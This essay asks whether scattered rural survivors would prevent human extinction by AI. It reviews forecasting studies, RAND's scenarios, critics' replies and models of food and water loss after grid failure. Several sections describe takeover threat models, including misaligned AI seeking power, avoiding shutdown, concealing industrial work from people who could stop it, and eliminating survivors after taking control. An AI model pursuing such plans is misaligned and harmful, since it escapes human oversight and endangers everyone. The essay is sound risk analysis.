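# Scattered rural survivors as an obstacle to human extinction by AI

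## What extinction, takeover and infrastructure collapse each mean

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that AI systems killed every human being, on purpose or as a side effect of something else. Researchers disagree about whether it could happen. Some doubters argue that an AI might wreck the systems cities depend on and still fail to reach everyone, because people also live in remote villages, on islands and in mountains, and many of them grow their own food. Judging this argument requires some care with terms, because writers use "extinction", "takeover" and "collapse" to mean quite different things.

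If the electricity grid failed in every country and were never repaired, fuel deliveries would stop, as would the pumps that fill the water mains. People in cities would soon run short of water, then of food. But villagers who hoe their fields by hand, save seed from each harvest and carry water from a spring would farm the next season much as they had before.

An AI that had caused all this and aimed to kill everyone would still have to find the village and every other place like it, then kill the people there, make their land unliveable or wait for them to die out. It would have to do this after ruining the economy that built and powered its own machines. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lists what an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical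 systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the capacity to keep going without people. He includes the last because the AI would have to take further steps after society collapsed to cause extinction.

### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their goals in directly, so a system's goals can differ from the ones its developers had in mind. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it is hostile to anyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that the danger comes from optimisation, because a system working towards almost any objective may do better with more resources, more freedom of action and nobody able to switch it off. They add that this depends on the system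 and its constraints, and that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

AI takeover means that misaligned AI seizes effectively all power over the world, whether or not people die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety group Redwood Research, excludes cases where AIs buy power from people in deals the AIs largely keep, and cases where a group of humans holds power through AIs it controls.

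The definition of takeover does not require killing. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people, if killing made success more likely, or almost nobody, for instance if the AI had a use for human allies in the meantime. He calls the topic very speculative, but guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of literal extinction. Of that expected half, extinction accounts for 25 percentage points. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points. So about half of the expected deaths occur in futures where some people survive.

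### Four different outcomes

Researchers have not agreed on how many deaths make a disaster a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, mentions one proposal that sets the threshold at ten million deaths and another that sets it at a tenth of the world's population. A disaster that only just met the higher threshold would leave more than seven billion people alive.

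A collapse of civilisation is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology, economic capacity and institutions that global society depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki also give no number for this, and they distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether people can ever recover from it, because societies might stay poor and disconnected for centuries and then rebuild. An infrastructure attack, which deliberately disables power, fuel, food supply and water systems, is one possible cause of collapse. The village survives a collapse, and very likely mass death elsewhere.

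Takeover without mass death is harder to picture because it need not involve physical destruction. People could remain numerous and well fed but lose any real say over their future, perhaps after decades of leaving decisions to machines that decided well. If that loss were permanent, many writers would call it an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because they define the term as the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

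Extinction is the death of every human. The other outcomes can all happen without it. An AI able to devastate the world's institutions would still need an additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors, as Sienicki and Sienicki note.

Public debate tends to treat these outcomes as one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected what others in the industry had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) built without better alignment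 methods, in which case "most people could die". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger was estimating the chance of extinction, Christiano was describing a takeover that might bring mass death, and Amodei's phrase could cover any of the four outcomes. It makes little sense to average or compare such statements until each speaker specifies the outcome.

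### Three definitions of extinction

"Extinction" has more than one meaning in the literature. The strictest definition is biological and requires that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remain. Vermeer's team at RAND used this standard. Under it, humanity is not yet extinct while a last group of people too old to have children is still alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a slightly looser condition, in which a catastrophe kills nearly everyone and leaves the survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

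Forecasters need a measurable definition of extinction. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction, whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2030, 2050 or 2100. That is about one person in every 1.6 million now alive. For 2100, the median AI specialist gave this a 3 percent chance and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, with medians of 12 percent and about 2 percent. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a similar gap for risks from any cause, with the median specialist giving a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction.

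Redwood Research's definition of extinction has a longer deadline and no threshold. Every human must be dead within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if the AI rewires their mind against their will so thoroughly that they become someone else, but not if they freely choose to live on as a digital copy.

These definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same future. Say that a misaligned AI takes over in 2060 and that by 2100 only 3,000 people are left, in a few high valleys. They farm, they have children, and their descendants are still there in 2500. For the tournament, humanity went extinct in the twenty-first century. By the other two definitions it survived. Changing the numbers a little changes who is right:

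| After a takeover in 2060 | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | All dead within 300 years, because of the takeover | Every human dead, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people in 2100, descendants alive in 2500 | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
| 40,000 people in 2100, the takeover's effects kill the last in 2300 | Survival | Extinction | Extinction |
| 3,000 people in 2100, the takeover's effects kill the last in 2460 | Extinction | Survival | Extinction |

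A few hundred people surviving in the hills would falsify a prediction that every human will die by a certain date, but not a forecast that counts 5,000 survivors as extinction. A deadline also makes a prediction of extinction less likely to come true, because a slow decline may continue past it.

### How a power failure reaches water and food

Piped water usually fails first, because most systems need electric pumps to move water and maintain pressure. In one simulation covered by *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025), power cuts after a hurricane lowered the resilience of drinking-water systems by nearly half. The review also reports that the return of power accounted for 89 percent of water systems' recovery.

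The effect on food would take longer. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what would happen to maize, rice, soybean and wheat if the grid failed worldwide. In the model, electric irrigation pumps stop at once. Irrigated land makes up about a fifth of the world's cultivated land but produces some 40 percent of its food. Factories stop making fertiliser and pesticides, so farmers share the existing stocks, about a tenth of normal use. Tractors run for roughly a year on stored diesel. Yields fall by 15 to 37 percent in that first year, depending on the crop, and are 35 to 48 percent below normal once the stocks are gone.

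Farmers who depend heavily on machines and bought-in chemicals have the most to lose. In the model, North America and Oceania end up almost 48 percent down, while Africa loses about 26 percent on average over both phases. The study probably understates the damage because it lacked the data to include the loss of improved crop varieties. It also assumes that enough transport survives to bring farmers their supplies and carry food away. If an infrastructure attack stopped the lorries as well, even the reduced harvest could not reach the cities, and people there would go hungry.

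Cuba has had a partial infrastructure collapse since January 2026, when it lost most of its imported oil. ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian crises, describes how the shortage spread from one system to the next in its briefing *Impact of the oil blockade on humanitarian needs* (2026). Power cuts of 12 to 20 hours a day became common, and 87 percent of the country's 3,300 water pumping stations run on grid electricity. About a million people relied on water lorries, which had too little diesel. Ports slowed, imported food sat at the docks, and crops spoiled on the way to city markets, which left less to buy and pushed up prices. Farmers could not run machinery or irrigation pumps in the planting season. By late August, failing pumps and ageing pipes had left nearly two million people in Havana facing a water emergency, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Cuba's Blackouts Leave Havana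 Thirsty as Pumps Fall Silent Again* (2026). Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) showed the capital still in blackout on 22 November.

Cuba's crisis also affected the countryside. ACAPS found some of the worst disruption in the eastern provinces, which a hurricane had already damaged, and in parts of the country water lorries came only once a month. Rural people turned to wells and rivers, which raised their risk of hepatitis A and diarrhoea. Living outside a city therefore protects people only to the extent that they have their own safe water and food. Cuba is still a mild case, because it pumps about 40 percent of the oil it needs, a Russian tanker and foreign aid have arrived, and the government can direct the available power to hospitals. The crisis is good evidence of how one failure leads to another, but a weak basis for estimating how many people would die if all the failures were permanent.

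### The debate over physical means

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 survey of scenarios, warned that "doom" can mean extinction, collapse or loss of control, and that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds. It sorted the scenarios into two broad paths, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. The scenarios include a rogue system attacking infrastructure as well as weapons of mass killing.

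The most systematic list of scenarios is in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), written to answer people who hear the warnings and ask "But how?" The paper defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans and excludes extinction through falling birth rates. Its five categories, in order, are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by a state, an institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. A plan to kill only some people counts as intent if nearly everyone dies of it. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the earliest.

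The paper illustrates each category with a story, but only the story of an AI with its own intent to kill deals explicitly with the last survivors. In that story, the AIs win a war, keep the remaining humans content, build an economy that needs no people, and then use up the living world, including humans, for materials and fuel. In the other stories, automated armies escalate a war between states until it "kills almost all humans", a robotics company at war with governments releases a disease that kills most people within months, and a small group rehearses its attack in simulated worlds and then kills "most or all". The paper offers the unintentional case as one where everybody dies, but in its story machines cover farmland with solar panels because that pays better than crops, and most of the remaining people starve. Killing "almost all" humans is enough for omnicide, so these other stories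 can end with scattered rural survivors still alive.

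## The argument that humanity is too scattered to kill

The argument from dispersal is the claim that people are too numerous and too scattered for an AI to kill them all at a cost it would pay. Its holders usually put it in a sentence or two. Spelled out for the case of an infrastructure attack, it has five premises, and each can fail in its own way:

1. An infrastructure attack leaves many scattered people alive. If it does not, the attack is enough to end humanity and the argument has nobody left to protect.
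2. Enough of the survivors can continue the species. If they are too few, or too cut off from one another, they may farm for decades and still die out without the AI doing anything more.
3. Killing them would take a separate and costly effort. If one act could reach villages and cities alike, living far away would not help.
4. The AI lacks the means or the reason to make that effort. If it has both, it will hunt the survivors.
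5. Nothing else the AI does will kill them. If its factories and mines ruin the land, air or climate that people need, the survivors die even though the AI never went looking for them.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 59 percent sure of the whole set. The other 41 percent is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance of extinction, because people might still have some other protection. For example, an AI that could kill everyone with little effort might not have that goal. Premise 4 is also easier to satisfy than it seems, because it holds if the AI either has no machines that can search the mountains or has them but sees no use in searching.

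The first two premises have academic support. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts humanity's wide range of environments and its ability to learn about and respond to threats as advantages, but still thinks some catastrophes would be too large to avoid or defend against.

### The forecasters' case

Many people who make this argument took part in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they had to write down their reasons. The organisers recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and put them into teams for four stages of forecasting and debate. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded the people who best predicted the other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. Each team then summarised its members' reasons in a "rationale".

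One team called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. Another team cited figures showing that about two million people live in the Sahara, one of the most hostile places on Earth, and that roughly ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the wider world. The uncontacted peoples alone would be twice the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. A third team said that a single such group could survive even the worst engineered disease if it stayed fully isolated.

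Other arguments held that an AI would have little motive to kill people in remote places. Even a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. An AI that only wanted to avoid being switched off would not see such places as a threat. One team compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which pose so little danger to an AI that it would have no reason to exterminate them.

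The raccoon comparison works best for people who were never part of industrial society. It is weaker for a survivor who used to run a power station or serve in an army and might one day cause trouble again. It also depends on the AI killing people only when they get in its way. The team that stressed how much effort it would take to track everyone down accepted this limit, and concluded that an AI would have to be explicitly focused on extinction to achieve it.

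Some forecasters in the same teams disagreed. They pointed out that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet, and that people might die as a side effect of some other project. They gave the example of an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill humans and other animals. One reply was that an AI would have little need to use up the Earth because space has far more resources.

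### What the tournament's numbers can measure

Participants in the tournament forecast catastrophe and extinction separately, and dividing one median by the other gives a rough idea of how likely they thought it was that a catastrophe would not kill everyone.

| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe divided by extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
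| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |

Superforecasters thought extinction about 18 percent as likely as catastrophe, and experts thought it 25 percent as likely. Those shares are surprisingly close, given that the experts thought extinction eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Most of that gap came from their forecasts of catastrophe, which don't depend on whether scattered rural people survive.

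The ratios are only a loose test of the argument from dispersal. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity may stop there because governments responded, the weapon ran out or nobody wanted more deaths, and most survivors would live in or near towns. Remote villages matter only when the death toll approaches all of humanity. The medians also come from two different questions, and the person who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other.

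The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but thought nuclear weapons about a tenth as likely as AI to cause extinction. By those figures, only one or two in a hundred nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes. People are just as scattered in both cases, so the superforecasters seem to have expected that an AI might act against the survivors in ways that nuclear weapons cannot.

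Much of the superforecasters' optimism also came from doubts about AI itself. During the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median of 0.225 percent for extinction by 2100. Asked in the survey to assume that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070, they gave medians of 1 percent for extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The two dozen or so experts who answered had given a median of 2 percent for extinction by 2100, and under the same assumption they gave 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200. Under that assumption, then, the superforecasters placed most of the risk after 2100, while the experts placed nearly all of it before then.

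Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuading others.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The organisers wondered whether the two sides had not talked enough. In April and May 2023 they tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, with moderators, to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks arguing with 11 "concerned" participants. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of the concerned group. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant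 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. A few surviving villages would therefore not have been enough to prevent a catastrophe unless they also recovered.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, although three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited government and public reaction to AI. Nobody in that group raised their forecast. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

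Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the written disagreement into four areas: when very capable AI would arrive, how often an AI would have goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain hard. On the last, the skeptics made much the same arguments as the tournament teams. One, under the alias Ike, noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live by subsistence in rural areas, which would leave more than seven million alive even if everyone else died. Claire cited Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic capital of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Iqaluit would be a good place to wait out an epidemic, but its fuel and most of its groceries arrive by the same routes, so it is a poor example of a place that could survive an attack on infrastructure.

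The concerned group answered that an AI could change the world before it struck. Pascal imagined an AI-run economy that grew ever faster for years, until it was more than doubling annually. By then the AI would have won enough public favour to shape a world in which very few people lived out of reach, and it would know where those few were. Such an AI would not need to begin by attacking infrastructure, and the location of remote villages today would be a poor guide to who survived. Others in the group thought that people's failure to imagine a method was poor evidence that none existed, since the AI would be much cleverer than they were.

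In one video call, Wesley, from the concerned group, asked Blake, a skeptic, to imagine that a far more intelligent alien species had appeared on Earth, did not care about people and wanted an atmosphere that humans could not breathe. Wesley asked whether Blake would expect everyone to die or would still say that humans are hard to kill. If Blake still thought humans would survive, Wesley said, that was their disagreement. If not, they should be arguing about whether such an AI was coming. Blake would not rule out either position, and the moderator ended the call with the question unresolved.

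The study gives a better measure than the tournament of how much of the gap came from dispersal, because its participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the skeptics, a 32-fold difference. The concerned group's forecast of existential catastrophe was about 63 percent as high as its forecast of mass death, while the skeptics' was only 12 percent as high. The two groups therefore differed only about fivefold on whether mass death would lead to existential catastrophe, which is where scattered survivors matter. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise concluded that the dispute went deeper than whether a very small number of people would survive.

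Dispersal still mattered more to the skeptics than to the concerned participants. Five of seven skeptics who considered a question about progress in lethal technologies said that such progress would make them more worried. Only three of eight concerned participants said so, and four would not have changed their forecast. Many skeptics seem to have drawn confidence from the lack of a suitable weapon, while the concerned participants mostly assumed that a capable enough AI would find one.

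The two groups also started from different precedents. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both studies, the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents. This precedent weakens the argument that humanity is too scattered to kill, because mammoths were also scattered.

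The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, to at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years. These outcomes ranged from extinction to the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some skeptics explained that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm, which is close to saying that it would lack the means in premise 4.

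### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament's participants last changed these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than most of them expected. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

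The evidence does not show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on these short-range questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk.

The errors weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low estimate, which was their belief that very capable AI was far off. That belief seems to have lowered their estimate substantially, since the estimate rose more than fourfold when they assumed such AI by 2070. The errors have less bearing on the argument about remote people in the Sahara or Papua New Guinea, because an AI that arrives early still has to reach them, although it has more of the century to do so.

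The estimates that drew most attention in late 2026 came from individuals rather than from a panel with scoring rules. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, more than three times what the median expert in the tournament had given for the rest of the century. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Both had worked closely on AI, but neither predicted whether scattered survivors would live, and the 2022 and 2023 medians are not evidence of what superforecasters would say today.

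### RAND's three scenarios

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether an AI could physically cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They then tried to disprove this by examining three possible means: nuclear weapons, disease and the deliberate heating of the planet.

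*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* reaches its firmest conclusion about nuclear weapons. The world's nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. The report found that even if an AI fired all of them, people would be too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there would be too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. It found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The argument from dispersal is strongest here because each warhead destroys only one area, leaving survivors elsewhere.

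Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, far more than the few thousand who could eventually revive the species. But that total doesn't show how scattered the survivors would be. If one person in 10,000 survived regardless of where they lived, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages of 500 would have none. A village the disease never reached would still have everybody and be far better placed to carry on.

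The team thought that engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, so human survival would depend on the villages it didn't reach. Isolated communities would shut themselves off once they heard what was happening, and the AI would have to make a further effort to reach them. This is premise 3 almost word for word. The team could not decide whether disease was a likely extinction risk and would not rule it out.

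Heating the planet was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, so being scattered would not protect people. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team could not see what AI in particular would contribute.

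The report also considers attacks that combine several methods, so that no single one would need to be nearly as thorough. A small population that survived such an attack would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the team thought the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people were left to continue the species.

The team concluded that in every scenario the AI would need all four capabilities on Vermeer's list. The aim of causing extinction would give it the reason in premise 4, and the other three (physical control, deception and independence from people) would give it the means. Premise 4 is therefore false for an AI with all four. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one, perhaps without intending to.

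An AI's need to run without human maintainers matters most if it attacks infrastructure. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once a pandemic had killed enough people. An AI that disabled the grid on purpose would face this problem on the first day, unless it had already built its own power supply and repair machines. If it had not, scattered people would have a good chance of outlasting it.

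The RAND team found mixed support for its hypothesis. It found that dispersal would save humanity from extinction by nuclear weapons, might or might not save it from disease, and would not help against extreme heating. Vermeer sums up by saying that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but that it is "not absurd" to say it could.

### What the critics owe

About a month after RAND's report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). One of its two main objections was that RAND had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. The Observatory argued that assuming such a limit means predicting the plans of something far more intelligent than we are.

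The Observatory's other objection was that an AI could take control first and cause human extinction later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI might likewise take control while killing relatively few people. It could then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time, if that were its goal.

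The Dutch example is better evidence about governments than about villages. The Dutch state surrendered on behalf of people it already administered, through officials, police and registers that the occupiers could take over. A remote settlement that barely deals with its own government would not come under an AI's control in the same way. The objection still shows that RAND left out timing. Reaching the last survivors would be much harder for an AI in the middle of a war than for one that had already won.

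Some readers of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* were not persuaded. One thought the essay would have benefited from a concrete example. Another argued that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools, so RAND's critics should first name a strategy that RAND had missed. The same reader thought bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction.

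The burden of proof depends on the claim. If someone says that extinction by AI is likely, it is fair to ask how it would happen, and "something we cannot imagine" is a weak answer because it could support any prediction. But RAND's hypothesis was that no such scenario could be described, and checking three methods cannot rule out all the others. The possibility of unforeseen technology is a good reason not to be certain that an AI would lack the means, but it does not tell us how likely the AI is to have them. Concern about misuse also helps explain why few detailed cases are in print. The tournament's organisers kept some questions about disease out of the main event because their funders feared spreading dangerous information.

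RAND's own report contains a concrete example the critics could have used. The team doubted the heating scenario partly because an AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort from people who could stop it. After a successful takeover, nobody would have the power to stop the AI, so it would no longer need to hide.

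## Who would still be alive after power, food and water systems failed

Nearly half of humanity is rural, but fewer people farm, and fewer still can feed themselves by farming. The boldest version of the argument from dispersal, in which billions survive, depends on the assumption that rural people are farmers who can feed themselves.

### The number of rural people

About 3.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 42 percent, are rural by their governments' definitions. But those definitions vary widely. The minimum population for an urban settlement is 200 in Denmark and 50,000 in Japan.

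The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) is the first edition to use a single worldwide definition of cities, towns and countryside alongside national definitions. Researchers used censuses and satellite images of buildings to estimate how many people live in each square kilometre of land. A city is a cluster of at least 50,000 people with at least 1,500 per square kilometre. A town is a cluster of at least 5,000 people with at least 300 per square kilometre, and everything else is countryside. By this definition, 45 percent of people live in cities, 36 percent in towns and 19 percent, about 1.6 billion, in the countryside. That rural total is almost 1.9 billion lower than the total under national definitions.

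The gap comes mostly from places that count as towns under the worldwide rule but as villages under national ones, especially in South and Central Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Many people in them probably farm. At 300 people per square kilometre, each person has a third of a hectare. If all of it were farmed, at a modest yield of one tonne of grain per hectare, it would produce about 330 kilograms a year, which is more than one person eats. A crowded farming village in northern India can therefore count as a town even if most families in it live off their land. The lower total leaves such people out, and the higher one includes many shopkeepers, teachers and commuters.

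Both totals also include rural people in rich countries. Even under the stricter rule, more people live in the countryside than in either towns or cities in France, Poland and Finland, as in Chad, Mali and Zambia. Without shops, rural people in the first three countries would fare very differently from those in the last three.

### Farming and feeding oneself

Self-provisioning people get their food and water from their own land, herds, waters or wild sources and buy little. A family in the highlands of Papua New Guinea that lives mainly on sweet potatoes from its own gardens is self-provisioning, as are some herders, fishers and forest peoples who grow few crops or none. People can live in the countryside or farm without being self-provisioning. A nurse who drives to work from a French village may grow no food. A farmer in Iowa with 400 hectares of maize and soybeans produces far more food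 than a family could eat, but sells nearly all of it as animal feed or raw material and buys groceries.

Governments count rural people and farm workers, but there is no worldwide census of people who could feed themselves if the shops closed for good. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from disasters for the Forethought Foundation, guesses in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* that there are between one and two billion subsistence farmers, roughly an eighth to a quarter of humanity. Even these farmers are rarely cut off from the wider economy.

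Many small farmers have too little land to feed their families all year. A harvest may last eight or nine months, after which they have to buy food. Families often sell part of the harvest straight away, when prices are low, to pay debts or school fees, and then buy grain in the lean months before the next one. Others use their best land for coffee, cotton or tobacco and buy much of their food. An attack in the lean months would leave such families hungry within weeks.

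Fertiliser replaces the nitrogen that each crop takes out of the soil. Small-scale rice and wheat growers in Asia use a lot of it. Without it, their yields would fall the next season unless they had enough manure or could switch to beans and other plants that add nitrogen. Seed would be a problem mainly for maize. Most of the world's maize grows from hybrid seed, which farmers buy every year because seed saved from the harvest gives a much poorer crop.

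Even people who own no machinery may need fuel, because they hire a tractor for a day at ploughing time or take their grain to a diesel mill. Pumps matter more in dry places. A farmer can lift water from a shallow well with a bucket or a treadle pump, but hardly any from a borehole 50 metres deep. A village with a hand pump has safe drinking water only until a part wears out.

Medicine keeps farmers alive and able to work. Malaria tends to peak in the rainy season, when the fields need the most labour. Without drugs, vaccines, clean dressings or a clinic for difficult births, death rates would rise towards those of the nineteenth century. That would be terrible, but the world's population still grew during that century.

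### Harvests without industry

The global model by Moersdorf and colleagues gives the best available estimates of how far crop yields would fall. The researchers divided the world's cropland into cells about nine kilometres across and fitted a statistical model that relates each cell's yield to its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, adjusting for climate and soil. In effect, they compared fields that have industrial inputs with similar fields that do not. They then used the model to predict yields with only the inputs that would remain after a worldwide grid failure. The four crops they modelled supply 57 percent of the calories people eat.

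The crops differ in how much they lose and in which input matters most to them.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% | Irrigation |
| Rice | 32% | 35% | Nitrogen |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% | Machinery |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% | Nitrogen |

Soybean yields hold up fairly well until the diesel runs out, because soybeans can take nitrogen from the air. Nearly all of the fall in rice yields comes in the first year, when the pumps stop and fertiliser becomes scarce.

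In Europe and South America, the losses rise from about 25 percent in the first year to 44 percent afterwards, and parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent. Asia loses about 32 percent on average over the two periods, closer to Africa's 26 percent. These averages give more weight to places that produce more, so they mostly reflect big commercial farms. A family that hoes its own plot and buys no fertiliser has fewer inputs to lose and might lose less of its harvest than the average for its continent.

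The model is least reliable for that family. It tends to overestimate yields on land that already produces little, and the researchers dropped many African grid cells because of gaps in the data. It also leaves out tools, farmers' skills and the health of draught animals, and including most of these would probably increase the predicted loss. An earlier estimate from existing literature was that yields would fall by 60 percent, to pre-industrial levels. Since the model probably understates the loss, 60 percent is a reasonable pessimistic case.

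The same percentage loss of yield would hurt some households far more than others. A household that grows exactly what it eats would run short after any loss. To get through a 26 percent loss without outside help, a household must normally grow 1.35 times what it needs. The multiple rises to 1.9 for a 48 percent loss and 2.5 for a 60 percent loss. Families that usually sell much of their crop could eat it instead, and people could eat grain that now goes to animals. Families that already buy food for part of the year would have no such margin.

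Some research is much more hopeful. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, modelled the lost farm output and concluded that non-industrial replacements could feed everyone on Earth several times over. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, found that nearly everyone could also have water, sanitation, shelter and basic medicine in the short and medium term. Both studies estimate what is technically possible, so they give an upper limit on survival rather than a forecast. To reach that limit, people would have to learn the methods, agree on them and share the food while telephones, transport and probably governments were failing, perhaps with an AI working against them.

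Factories could not make up the food shortfall, because they would need the electricity and natural gas that an infrastructure attack would cut off. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) considers a disaster in which every farm fails but industry survives. Some countries might then be able to feed everyone on edible microbes and synthetic food. In the United States, this would take about 6 percent of the country's electricity and 16 percent of its natural gas.

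Trade could not make up for the lost food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that most countries would lose between 25 and 50 percent of their food imports from lower yields alone, without counting the effects of ports losing power or ships running out of fuel. The world's food reserves normally last four to seven months, and much of that food is in silos far from the people who would need it.

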